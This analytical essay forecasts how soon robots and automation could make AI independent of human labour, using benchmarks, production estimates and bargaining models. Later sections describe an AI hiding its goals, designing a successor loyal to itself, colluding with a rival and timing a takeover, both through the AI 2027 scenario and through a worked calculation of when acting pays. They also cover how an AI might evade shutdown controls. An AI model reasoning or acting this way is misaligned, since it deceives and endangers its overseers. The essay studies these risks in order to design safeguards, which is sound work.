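*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a larger study of an earlier OpenAI model, gives some idea of how that model would cope with repairs and unfamiliar sites. It reports nearly perfect scores on some simulated benchmarks and 81.9 percent on a harder one, when the model could take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model used the extra steps to notice mistakes and try again. On eight real robot set-ups, it was good at picking things up from a table but had trouble with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. It also couldn't just keep retrying, because a real robot has mechanical limits and can do damage.

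The model often could not work out why a task had failed, and it did not reliably recover from serious mistakes. Finding the cause of a failure is most of a repair technician's job, so this weakness matters more than clumsiness with laundry. Studying demonstrations beforehand raised the model's success on four tasks from about 71 to 91 percent, but demonstrations helped less when the new task differed from them. An AI sending a robot to a mine for the first time might have no demonstrations from that mine.

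Robots can also misjudge what is around them. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues put five Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well when they read a description of a situation, but much less well when they had to see it. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenes to provoke failures, so these are not everyday error rates. Still, a robot working at an electrical substation could make similar mistakes.

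### How fast ability is improving

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot tests into one index. It measures progress by the odds that the best current system outscores a fixed system from 2024. Those odds doubled about every five months for two years, but since September 2026 they have doubled about every five weeks.

On a benchmark that uses real robots, the top language model still completed only one in ten of the hardest tasks. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground predicts that the model's successors would complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year at the recent pace, or about a quarter of them at the slower two-year pace. The result could plausibly fall anywhere between the two, because the recent pace is based on only three months of data and mostly on two models released within about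 a week of each other.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoid robots are of so little use. Cotra leans toward blaming their brains, while Lee emphasizes their bodies. He points to the human hand, which is full of touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. He is also concerned about durability, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, while a human body can work for decades.

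Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, agrees with Cotra in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He notes that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. Amputees have farmed and welded using a hook with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. This is good evidence that skill can make up for crude hands. The progress since September also supports this view, because most of it came from new software tested on existing benchmarks.

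None of this addresses Lee's point about durability. Software might drive a motor more gently, but the motor will still wear out, and a half-hour benchmark can't measure how long that takes.

### How many robots can factories make?

Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They are not confident this trend will last, because the numbers are still tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing, as few humanoids could do useful work. Companies sold about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. These already do useful work, and their production takes about eight years to double.

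If robots became able to do most manual jobs, buyers would want as many as factories could make. Manufacturers would first need more factories. If money were no constraint, a company in China might build and equip one in six to nine months, but in most Western countries it would take two years or more. Converting an existing car plant could take six to ten months. Until the new or converted factories opened, production could not rise much faster than it already was.

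The scarcest parts would probably be precision gears. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, so a robot needs a gearbox called a reducer at each major joint to trade speed for force. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière used includes six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if all of them went into humanoids, there would be enough of each type for only 500,000 robots a year.

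Manufacturers can raise that limit. Reducers must be made to micrometer precision, which is far less demanding than chipmaking, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. But hands with many small joints could triple the number of reducers in each robot. If skilled repairs turned out to need such hands, the robots most useful to an AI would also need the most reducers, which are the scarcest part.

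Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. Building factories would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of fast production. They consider 1.5–3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible if gear makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. If humanoid production grew as tank, aircraft and drone production has in wartime, it would reach 10–30 million a year, but that estimate doesn't account for gear production.

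The estimate assumes that ordinary managers and workers run the expansion and that robots do not help to build robots, so very capable AI could make the expansion faster than estimated. But the surge may not come in 2027, because companies will not order millions of robots that fail half the time at simple tasks such as sweeping the floor.

Expanding production would also take a lot of people, so an AI trying to replace its human workers quickly would first need more of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that to make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need roughly 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

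### Production since the estimate

Robot makers have so far kept up much of the pace that Denain and Rivière distrusted. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 and another 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total of more than 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Denain and Rivière estimate 16,000 for 2025, so shipments would be doubling about every seven months.

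The comparison mixes two counts made in different ways, and counts vary widely. For the first half of 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) also reports a second firm's estimate of 19,100 worldwide and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese vendors alone shipped more than 30,000. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) cites another industry report that puts Chinese shipments above 40,000. The lower figures fit better with those of the largest maker, AgiBot, which reported shipping 9,700 humanoids in that half-year, a 43 percent share of Counterpoint's total (Global Times, *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

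Shipment figures overstate how much human work these robots replace. Counterpoint attributes most of the third-quarter growth to robots that serve customers in parks, shops and other public places. Building a robot that performs tea ceremonies for tourists gives its maker experience, but the robot doesn't replace workers at a power station.

Production is also concentrated in China, whose companies made more than 97 percent of the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of the year, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). An AI that controlled only the United States would have plenty of data centers but would have to import robots or build an industry to make them.

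### When robots build robots

Growth could become much faster once robots can make robots. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for the research group Forethought, divide this "industrial explosion" into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, which they roughly estimate would raise physical output tenfold. That gain happens only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. But if some of the extra output went into robot factories, the second stage would begin with far more of these factories.

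In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work. One factory would make parts for machines in another, and the network as a whole, rather than any single robot, could make more of everything in it, including more factories. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

The speed of the second stage would depend on how long a robot economy takes to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways and get about a year both times.

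The first way is to compare what factories produce with what they are worth. If a billion dollars' worth of factories made a billion dollars' worth of new factories each year, the stock would double every year. American manufacturing added about $2.60 of value in 2022 for every $5.40 of buildings and machinery, so a doubling would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar argue that superhumanly good management could make this two to four times faster, so they estimate a year or less.

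That last factor is a guess, and without it the estimate stays at two years. The ratio also counts all value as equally useful for growth, though some products, such as soft drinks, can't be used to build factories. Manufacturing is only part of what would have to double, since the new factories would need mines and power stations too.

The second way to estimate the speed is to calculate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock might do three times as much, and skilled direction might double that, so its work would be worth 40,000 × 3 × 2 = $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would earn that back in 100,000 / 240,000 of a year, or five months.

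But the $100,000 figure is based on robots made in existing factories, and nobody could double the world's factories in five months at today's prices. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Davidson and Hadshar lower it to about one year by assuming that AI replaces the engineers and managers, whose pay might be half the cost.

They are right to put less weight on this method. It uses the price of today's robots but assumes they can do everything a person can, and a robot that good might cost much more. It also values the robots' work at human wages, but those wages would soon fall if millions of robots were competing for the same jobs. At the end of the appendix with both calculations, they say early doublings would probably take "a few years", so "about one year" is best read as a rough order of magnitude.

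Binder reaches a similar figure by a better method. He uses official tables that record what each of 402 American industries buys from the others and what equipment it owns, so his estimate includes the steel, electricity and mining needed to make each robot. He finds that if robots and AI did all the work and the economy reinvested everything it made, output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The tables describe production methods from 2017, so he is not relying on new inventions.

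Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that has already automated everything. Starting from today's economy, he expects total output to take several years to double and electricity to take about four. Robot production would grow faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. This growth begins only when an AI can do any job a person could do remotely, and Binder assumes that such an AI could also operate robots. The late-2026 results make that assumption more plausible for sorting parts than for diagnosing a failed pump.

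### A billion robots a year?

The writer Benjamin Todd expects much larger numbers than Denain and Rivière do. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, he suggests that converted car factories could produce about a billion humanoids a year, perhaps within five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing about 1,500 kilograms, or 135 billion kilograms in total. If the converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could make about 840 million a year.

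Weight is a poor guide to how hard something is to make. Building a billion humanoids a year of the kind Denain and Rivière describe would require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current annual production. Todd acknowledges that some component might become the bottleneck and that growth would take far longer without the car factories. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, production would have to double every year for about 17 years to reach a billion. Todd guesses that help from superintelligent AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in the past.

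Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster, replied to Todd with even faster estimates, which he called "wild guesses". He thought that if people treated humanoids as the key to winning a world war, they could increase production tenfold every year and get from 10,000 to a billion in five years. He guessed it might take about one year with superintelligent AI in charge of the whole process.

The wartime record he cites does not support the first of these guesses. He says production of combat aircraft rose about tenfold in the first year or two of the Second World War and then roughly doubled each year. If robot production did the same, it would rise from 10,000 to 100,000 in the first year and to 1.6 million after five years, which is close to the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable. The second guess can't be checked against history, because no superintelligent AI has run a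 factory. Even such an AI would have to wait for concrete to set and for the first gear-cutting machines to make more of their kind.

### How long would it take to make 30 million robots?

Suppose an AI needed 30 million humanoids, about one for each person in a workforce of tens of millions. Companies made 16,000 in 2025. If robots never wore out, the AI would have enough when the total ever made passed 30 million. If annual production doubles every year, the total after n years of production is

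16,000 × (2ⁿ − 1)

The total reaches 16.4 million after ten years, at the end of 2034, and 32.8 million a year later, so it passes the target of 30 million in 2035. If production doubles every six months, it grows fourfold each year and the total passes 30 million in 2031. If production doubles every 24 months, the total passes 30 million in 2044.

Todd assumes that a humanoid working around the clock would last three years and that maintenance would roughly double the cost of the hardware. In the table, a robot with a three-year life works during the year it is made and the next two. If robots last only three months, a quarter of those made each year are working at any one time.

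| Working life | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wear | 2031 | 2035 | 2044 |
| 3 years | 2031 | 2036 | 2045 |
| 1 year | 2031 | 2036 | 2047 |
| 3 months | 2032 | 2038 | 2051 |

A short robot lifespan delays the date only a little, because most robots in existence are new when production is growing quickly. It matters much more once production levels off. To keep 30 million robots at work, factories would have to replace 10 million a year if each lasted three years. If each lasted three months, they would have to replace 120 million a year, which is more than the world's annual production of cars.

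If production levelled off at 3 million robots a year, the top of the range that Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable, robots that never wore out would reach 30 million in about ten years. If each robot lasted only three years, the total would stop rising at 9 million, because every new robot would replace one that had just failed. Lee's point about the elbow motor could therefore determine whether robots take over the work at all, but only if gears or something else limits production.

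Growth so far falls between the rates in the first two columns. Doubling every six months would mean 64,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubling every year would mean 32,000, while Counterpoint's figures suggest about 54,000. Production would have to double every eight or nine months from 2025 to reach 1.5–3 million a year in 2030. If that pace continued, the total would pass 30 million in 2032 or 2033.

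The target of 30 million is uncertain. A robot that worked day and night might replace three people, and an AI that only wanted to keep a few campuses running would need far fewer robots. Many of the machines would not be humanoid. But halving the target brings the date forward by only one doubling time, which is a year in the middle column. The date depends much more on how fast production grows. The calculation also assumes that every robot can do the work it is meant to take over. If the first useful model arrived in 2030, robots made before then would not count toward the target.

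### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee's median forecast is fifty years, with a chance below 10 percent that it happens within twenty and a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never does. Both made these forecasts in 2026, before the latest robot results.

Cotra expects companies to automate physical work and office work in parallel, as they are already trying to do. She also expects AI to become much better at teaching itself unfamiliar jobs, which would help with jobs too rare for anyone to train a robot to do. If she is right that poor control has held humanoids back more than poor hardware has, each improvement in AI would make robots already in use more capable.

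Lee expects that once somebody builds a humanoid robot that matches a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years before there are 100 million or more that are cheap and easy to repair. He bases this on seeing earlier robots take longer than expected. Six years before the conversation, he visited Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunch along sidewalks at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He also cites Waymo's driverless cars, which handled about 99 percent of situations a decade ago and then took years to become reliable enough.

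He also thinks companies will often have no reason to automate the last part of a job. A machine bolted to the floor may do 99 percent of the work more cheaply than a humanoid could, while a person carries parts to it and fixes it when it breaks. This is his best argument against a short timeline, because an AI is not self-sufficient until somebody has automated the last 1 percent too. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do these leftover jobs all at once, much as language models learned to write essays and code at about the same time.

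Robot forecasts have been too optimistic before, which supports Lee. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. This record is a good reason to add some years to anyone's estimate, but a weaker reason to add forty, because general-purpose software that can run a robot it was not built for is new.

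The production table also makes Lee's forecast look too slow if manufacturing is the obstacle. By 2046, twenty years from 2026, production that doubled only every 24 months would have supplied 30 million working robots if each lasted about three years. To put the chance of self-sufficiency below 10 percent, Lee has to expect useful robots to arrive late, robots to break down too often, or people to keep doing the last 1 percent. All three are possible, and the tests so far provide the least evidence about repair, which affects each of them.

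If robot production doubled every year, there would be enough robots in 2035 or 2036, just in time to meet Cotra's ten-year forecast. They would also have to be running mines and chip factories by then. Production is now more than doubling each year, but most of the new robots go to shops and parks.

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even fairly poor ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs to suit clumsy hands. Tripling production in a year looks like the start of such a rise, and the gains in control since September also support Cotra's view. Neither development has shown that a robot can work for years without a technician nearby. The chance of self-sufficiency within twenty years now seems well above 10 percent, but Cotra's five-year possibility would need doubling every six months to continue almost without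 interruption, or a route that does not depend on robots.

### Routes that bypass robots

Cotra thinks such a route might exist. She imagines superintelligent AI systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research until they produce tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. She suggests the AI systems might eventually run inside microscopic machines resembling bacteria, which could replicate within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines would need no gear factories and perhaps no chip factories.

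Living things show that fast copying is physically possible. Davidson and Hadshar note that some bacteria double in hours, fruit-fly populations in days and rats in about six weeks. They use these examples to argue that the number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, makes a case for weekly doubling. But bacteria are too simple to build an economy, as Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge, and fruit flies can't do industrial work such as repairing transformers. The examples don't show how long it would take to design an organism that could do such work, or whether anybody can.

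This route is far more speculative than humanoids. Humanoids have sales figures, benchmarks and a known list of parts, while nobody has a prototype of a self-copying machine that could keep an AI running. Lee accepts that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight. Aircraft outdo birds in many ways, but engineers are far from building a machine that can land on a branch and use as little energy as a bird.

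Cotra claims only that it is hard to be confident that the probability is very low. They disagree about how quickly a system far more intelligent than any person could invent radically new technology, and there is no direct evidence on that. If such rapid invention did happen, counting robots would give no warning. The early signs would appear in laboratories, where an AI would still need people, or a few good robots, to run its experiments.

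## When would refusing to work stop giving people leverage?

Whichever route AI takes to self-sufficiency, it will probably still need some people for a time. Those people could refuse to work, but their refusal wouldn't stop the work if enough others could do the same job.

### The refusal threshold

Suppose a task needs K people and N people are qualified to do it. If a share r of them refuses, N × (1 − r) are still willing, and the task stops only when that number is smaller than K. The refusal threshold, the share of qualified workers who must refuse before a task cannot be done, is therefore

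1 − K/N

| Situation | K | N | Share that must refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task needs most of the qualified staff | 900 | 1,000 | More than 10% |
| Automation cuts the staff it needs by nine-tenths | 90 | 1,000 | More than 91% |
| An AI can coach almost anyone through the task | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% |

In the first case, 101 people can stop the work. In the second, even if 800 of the same 1,000 workers walked out, which would be very hard to organize, the remaining 200 would be more than enough to continue. Automation raises the number of people who must refuse by lowering K, and AI-directed human labor raises it by increasing N. Both can happen long before machines replace every worker.

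The threshold can also fall again. If hardly anyone trains for a job that employs only 90 people, N might eventually shrink from 1,000 to 100, and the threshold would return to 10 percent. The remaining specialists would have a lot of power over the task, but an AI would have only 100 people to bribe, threaten or keep happy.

A refusal also has to outlast the employer's stocks. A power station with 60 days of coal can keep running through a 40-day miners' strike. If stocks last S days and finding replacements takes R days, operations stop for R − S days, or not at all if the replacements arrive before the stocks run out. The refusal in the Ruhr did real damage because France took months to run the railways properly with its own staff. An AI would lose nothing if it had a month of spare parts and could coach newcomers through the same jobs in two weeks.

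### The dispute over the last tasks

Cotra and Timothy Lee both expect machines to take over most physical work before all of it. Lee thinks companies will automate 95 to 99 percent of many jobs, hire people for the rest, and then expand the whole system. The expansion matters because K depends on output as well as automation. If machines did 99 percent of the work and output grew a hundredfold, the remaining 1 percent would employ as many people as the whole job did before.

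Ajeya Cotra is more concerned about what happens if K falls to thousands or hundreds, since a few coerced or willing helpers could then be enough. Her argument works best if K is small, N is large and the helpers can get to the work. Lee assumes K stays in the millions or higher and the work is too scattered for any small group to cover.

The number of workers an AI needs matters less than either position suggests, because their leverage also depends on how easily it could replace them. If an AI needed 30 million people but could coach any of 3 billion through the work, it would run short only if more than 99 percent of them refused. If it needed only 900 people, but they were the only engineers who understood a particular chip-making machine, a few refusals could stop it. Cotra's argument therefore depends on the last helpers being fairly ordinary people, which is plausible only if AI has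 learned the specialists' knowledge by then.

Lee's point about location is stronger. Suppose 1,000 mines each need one worker, and 20,000 people could do the job. If they all lived in one town, mines would close only if more than 95 percent refused. A 90 percent refusal would leave 2,000 willing workers, enough to keep every mine open. But if 20 people lived near each mine, could work only there, and decided independently, the same refusal rate would close about 122 mines, because the chance that all 20 people at a given mine refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. The real number would probably be higher, since neighbors influence each other.

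An AI could fly in willing workers from other mines if it had time and permission to move them across borders. It might also manage without the mines closed by refusals, unless one of them was the only source of some material. Even so, the need for workers in many scattered places is the best reason to think that people could keep some leverage after extensive automation.

### When being needed is no longer enough

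People can also lose out while they are still useful. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, treats humanity and AI as two parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people gives them resources only in exchange for what they supply. If it could produce a share θ of its full output without them, cooperation is worth at most 1 − θ to it, so it will not give up more than that share of the resources.

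Let x be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. If x is also enough to keep people able to work, a bargain can leave both sides better off only when

x < 1 − θ

Suppose AI lets people produce four times as much from the same resources, so that they need only a quarter of the resources to live as well as before. An AI that could produce 60 percent of its output alone would give up as much as 40 percent of the resources for human help, which is more than people need. An AI that could produce 80 percent alone would give up at most 20 percent. People would then be worse off than before AI existed, even though a fifth of the AI's output still depended on them.

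People could also bargain by threatening sabotage. If they could destroy a share γ of the AI's full output, the condition becomes x < 1 − θ + γ. An AI that needed no human labor would then have a reason to treat people well only if people could destroy more than a quarter of its output. Mohseni assumes this share shrinks as AI becomes more capable, because the same sabotage would destroy a smaller part of a larger output.

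These results come from a simple model, and nobody knows the real values of θ or γ. The model probably overstates people's bargaining power, because it treats humanity as a single party that can withhold all its labor at once, and workers who bargained separately would usually get less.

An AI might also need people but have no reason to treat them well. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models families of AI systems that share the same software and so can all fail together. After such a failure, people help restore them. Helpful systems spread if people mainly restore the ones that have helped them, but if people restore everything without checking, unhelpful systems get the same repairs without the burden of helping.

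People's leverage can weaken even if robots never improve. The number of AI systems may grow much faster than the number of people available to restore them, so each system has less human help to gain by behaving well. People also have a reason to stop checking on the systems, because checking takes effort and everybody shares the benefits. Lo and Zhao find one lasting protection. If AI systems cannot restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they cannot drive people to extinction, though people might still end up much worse off.

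### Why a patient AI would wait

An AI that expected to become self-sufficient would have a good reason to cooperate until then. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025, describes how this might happen. A leading American company's AI, Agent-4, develops goals of its own. Researchers find signs of this, but in one of the two endings a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a more capable successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company.

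By December 2027, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it stays helpful. In 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones in which AI directs highly paid workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses as they build factories. By the end of the year, these factories make a million robots a month, which would require robot production to grow far faster than it has so far. Agent-5 then makes a secret deal with its Chinese rival, and a joint successor replaces them both in 2029. The successor waits even longer, because it is more certain to succeed if it has more power. It kills almost everyone in mid-2030, once people are in the way of its expansion.

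In this story, people probably lose their last chance of control in December 2027, when they still do nearly all the physical work. Their leverage is greatest then, and the refusal threshold for many tasks would be low, but hardly anyone sees a reason to refuse. Agent-5 is helping to produce new medicines and a booming economy, and workers in the zones are earning more than ever.

The scenario is a story, and it compares predicting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It shows that waiting could be a sensible plan, but not how likely an AI is to have such a plan. It also shows why years of good behavior by an AI that needs people would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed them.

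People have the opposite incentive. Mohseni borrows an idea from the theory of war: a side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to honor today's terms later, so the declining side may prefer to act while it still can. So people would do best to insist on safeguards early. But electricians who refused to connect a data center that was helping to cure diseases would need unusual foresight, and most of their neighbors would probably think they were wrong.

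### What could make an AI act sooner

Waiting is risky if the AI might lose its chance in the meantime. Developers could discover its goals and shut it down, replace it with a newer model, or change its goals by training it further. A rival AI could also take power first.

Suppose an AI has a 20 percent chance of taking over now and would have a 90 percent chance in three years. If it has a probability d of losing the opportunity each year, its chance of success if it waits is 0.9 × (1 − d)³. At a yearly risk of 10 percent, that chance is 66 percent, so it should wait. At 40 percent, it is only 19 percent, and acting now is slightly better.

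The yearly risk to a single model could easily be that high, because AI companies often replace their best model within a year. But an AI would have less to lose from being replaced if it expected its successor to share its goals. This is why it matters so much in AI 2027 that Agent-4 designs Agent-5. Preventing an AI from shaping its successors would make waiting less attractive to it, which could make an early attempt more likely.

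An AI with poor odds of taking over might instead argue openly for its goals, or offer something useful in exchange for resources or legal rights. Either would be safer than a takeover attempt that would probably fail, and people would learn that the AI's goals differed from theirs.

Competition between AI systems can also give people some protection. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misalignment and a huge difference in strength are not enough to guarantee catastrophe. It first considers people who can credibly punish a superintelligence, then a superintelligence that is too powerful to punish but must compete with rivals for what people produce. Next it drops the assumption that there are rivals, and finally the assumption that the AI has a long-term stake in humanity. Competition would protect people only while their output was worth competing for, so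 automation would weaken this protection too.

An AI's dependence on human labor either delays a takeover or makes it less likely to succeed. An early attempt could still kill many people, but the survivors would probably control some of the power stations and factories that the AI needed. A delay is useful only if people spend it learning to detect or correct dangerous goals, and an AI that behaves well makes that work look less urgent.

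### Losing leverage without a conflict

People could lose their leverage even if no AI planned to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they rely on human labor and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy and reasonably content. A culture that made its people unable to work would not last long. If AI did the work, governments and companies could neglect people without becoming poorer or weaker.

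The losses could reinforce each other. People who earned less would have less influence over politics, and a government that listened to them less would do less to protect their incomes. AI systems might also produce most of what people read and watch, and persuade them that handing over more decisions was sensible. People in power would stop worrying about the possibility of a strike, even if nobody had called one and lost.

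*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, compares this future to countries that live on oil revenue. Their governments depend less on citizens' work and so, the paper argues, have less reason to look after them. It urges governments to tax AI while they still have reason to. The comparison is useful, but the paper is wrong to suggest that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on public jobs and services while giving citizens little political power. This suggests rulers who don't need people's labor may still pay to keep them quiet, although Xu's evidence from China suggests they may pay less once surveillance makes dissidents easier to find.

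The main criticism of the theory is that it does not explain how everyone would lose power. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, rough notes on the Alignment Forum, points out that people would still own companies and machines after wages disappeared. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The notes accept that power could become extremely concentrated, but question why presidents and the heads of AI companies would let themselves lose it if truthful AI advisers could warn them. The notes estimate that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

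This is a good objection to the claim that all humans would lose control, but it shouldn't reassure most people. Someone who owns no shares and whose work nobody needs has little leverage, whether an AI or a billionaire is in charge. Even owners would depend on the state to enforce their property rights. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but people who lived entirely on investments would have no other source of income if a government seized their assets.

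The notes also suggest that people could respond to a gradual problem as it developed, with better knowledge and the help of AI. That is plausible early on but less so later, because people would be losing the influence they needed to respond.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that they include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it, as though no one would organize against it. He expects people to react to what they think AI will do, perhaps before it can do it, and thinks the resulting movements and countermovements could slow or reverse AI's spread. The American votes against data centers fit this account.

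Jedlička gives good reasons to expect resistance, but not to expect it to succeed. Its timing may matter more than its size. A movement that forms while companies still need builders, electricians and local approval can withhold labor or permits. One that forms twenty years later might be just as angry but have much less effect.

### Keeping some dependence on purpose

Governments could try to stop AI from becoming fully independent, for example by requiring people to control the electricity supply of large data centers. The refusal threshold suggests how to design such a rule. If five independent operators all had to approve a site's power supply each day, K would equal N and any one of them could cut it off. The five would have more leverage than millions of workers whom an AI could easily replace. But each could also shut down the site by mistake or for a bribe, so a real system might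 cut the power only if two or three of them refused.

Utilities already single out some kinds of computing for interruption. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, can require cryptocurrency miners to cut their demand to 5 percent of its recent peak, with two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Kazakhstan's state electricity provider cut off cryptocurrency miners when its grid was short of power.

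A hostile AI would be much harder to interrupt than a mining company. It could use backup generators, build its own power supply or move to data centers abroad. It might also attack the shutdown equipment. Hackers have already written malware, called TRITON, to tamper with the safety systems of industrial plants.

An AI could need people's permission without needing their labor. If robots could run a power station, a law that put people at the controls would give those people a way to do damage, which is γ in Mohseni's model, as long as the AI could not get past them. But the AI still would not depend on their work. To preserve that dependence, governments would have to stop companies from building some robots or teaching AI some skills.

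Deliberately keeping people in mines and factories would be expensive, because it would go against the commercial pressure to automate. Cotra thinks AI companies could even try to take over parts of the supply chain if suppliers were slow. A country that kept these workers would also fall behind one that didn't. Keeping people only in control of electric power would cost much less. Employing 10,000 operators at $200,000 each would cost $2 billion a year, although the delays they caused might cost more than their wages. If every utility in a country had to employ them, no domestic competitor would gain an advantage, but foreign competitors still could.

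The operators would also have to understand their work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes meaningful human agency as the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. It does not require people to supervise every action. A crew of any size that pressed whichever button an AI recommended would not meet this standard. For refusal to be a real option, operators would need to practise running the grid without AI regularly, and hospitals and water companies would need backup systems that also worked without AI.

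The notes on the Alignment Forum raise a fair objection to any permanent rule of this kind. If there were strong evidence that an AI was deeply aligned, keeping people in jobs it could do better would waste a great deal and might lead to worse decisions. Keeping AI dependent on people therefore makes most sense as a temporary precaution while researchers look for that evidence. It would have to come from examining the AI's reasoning and inner workings, or from testing the AI when it believed it no longer needed anyone.
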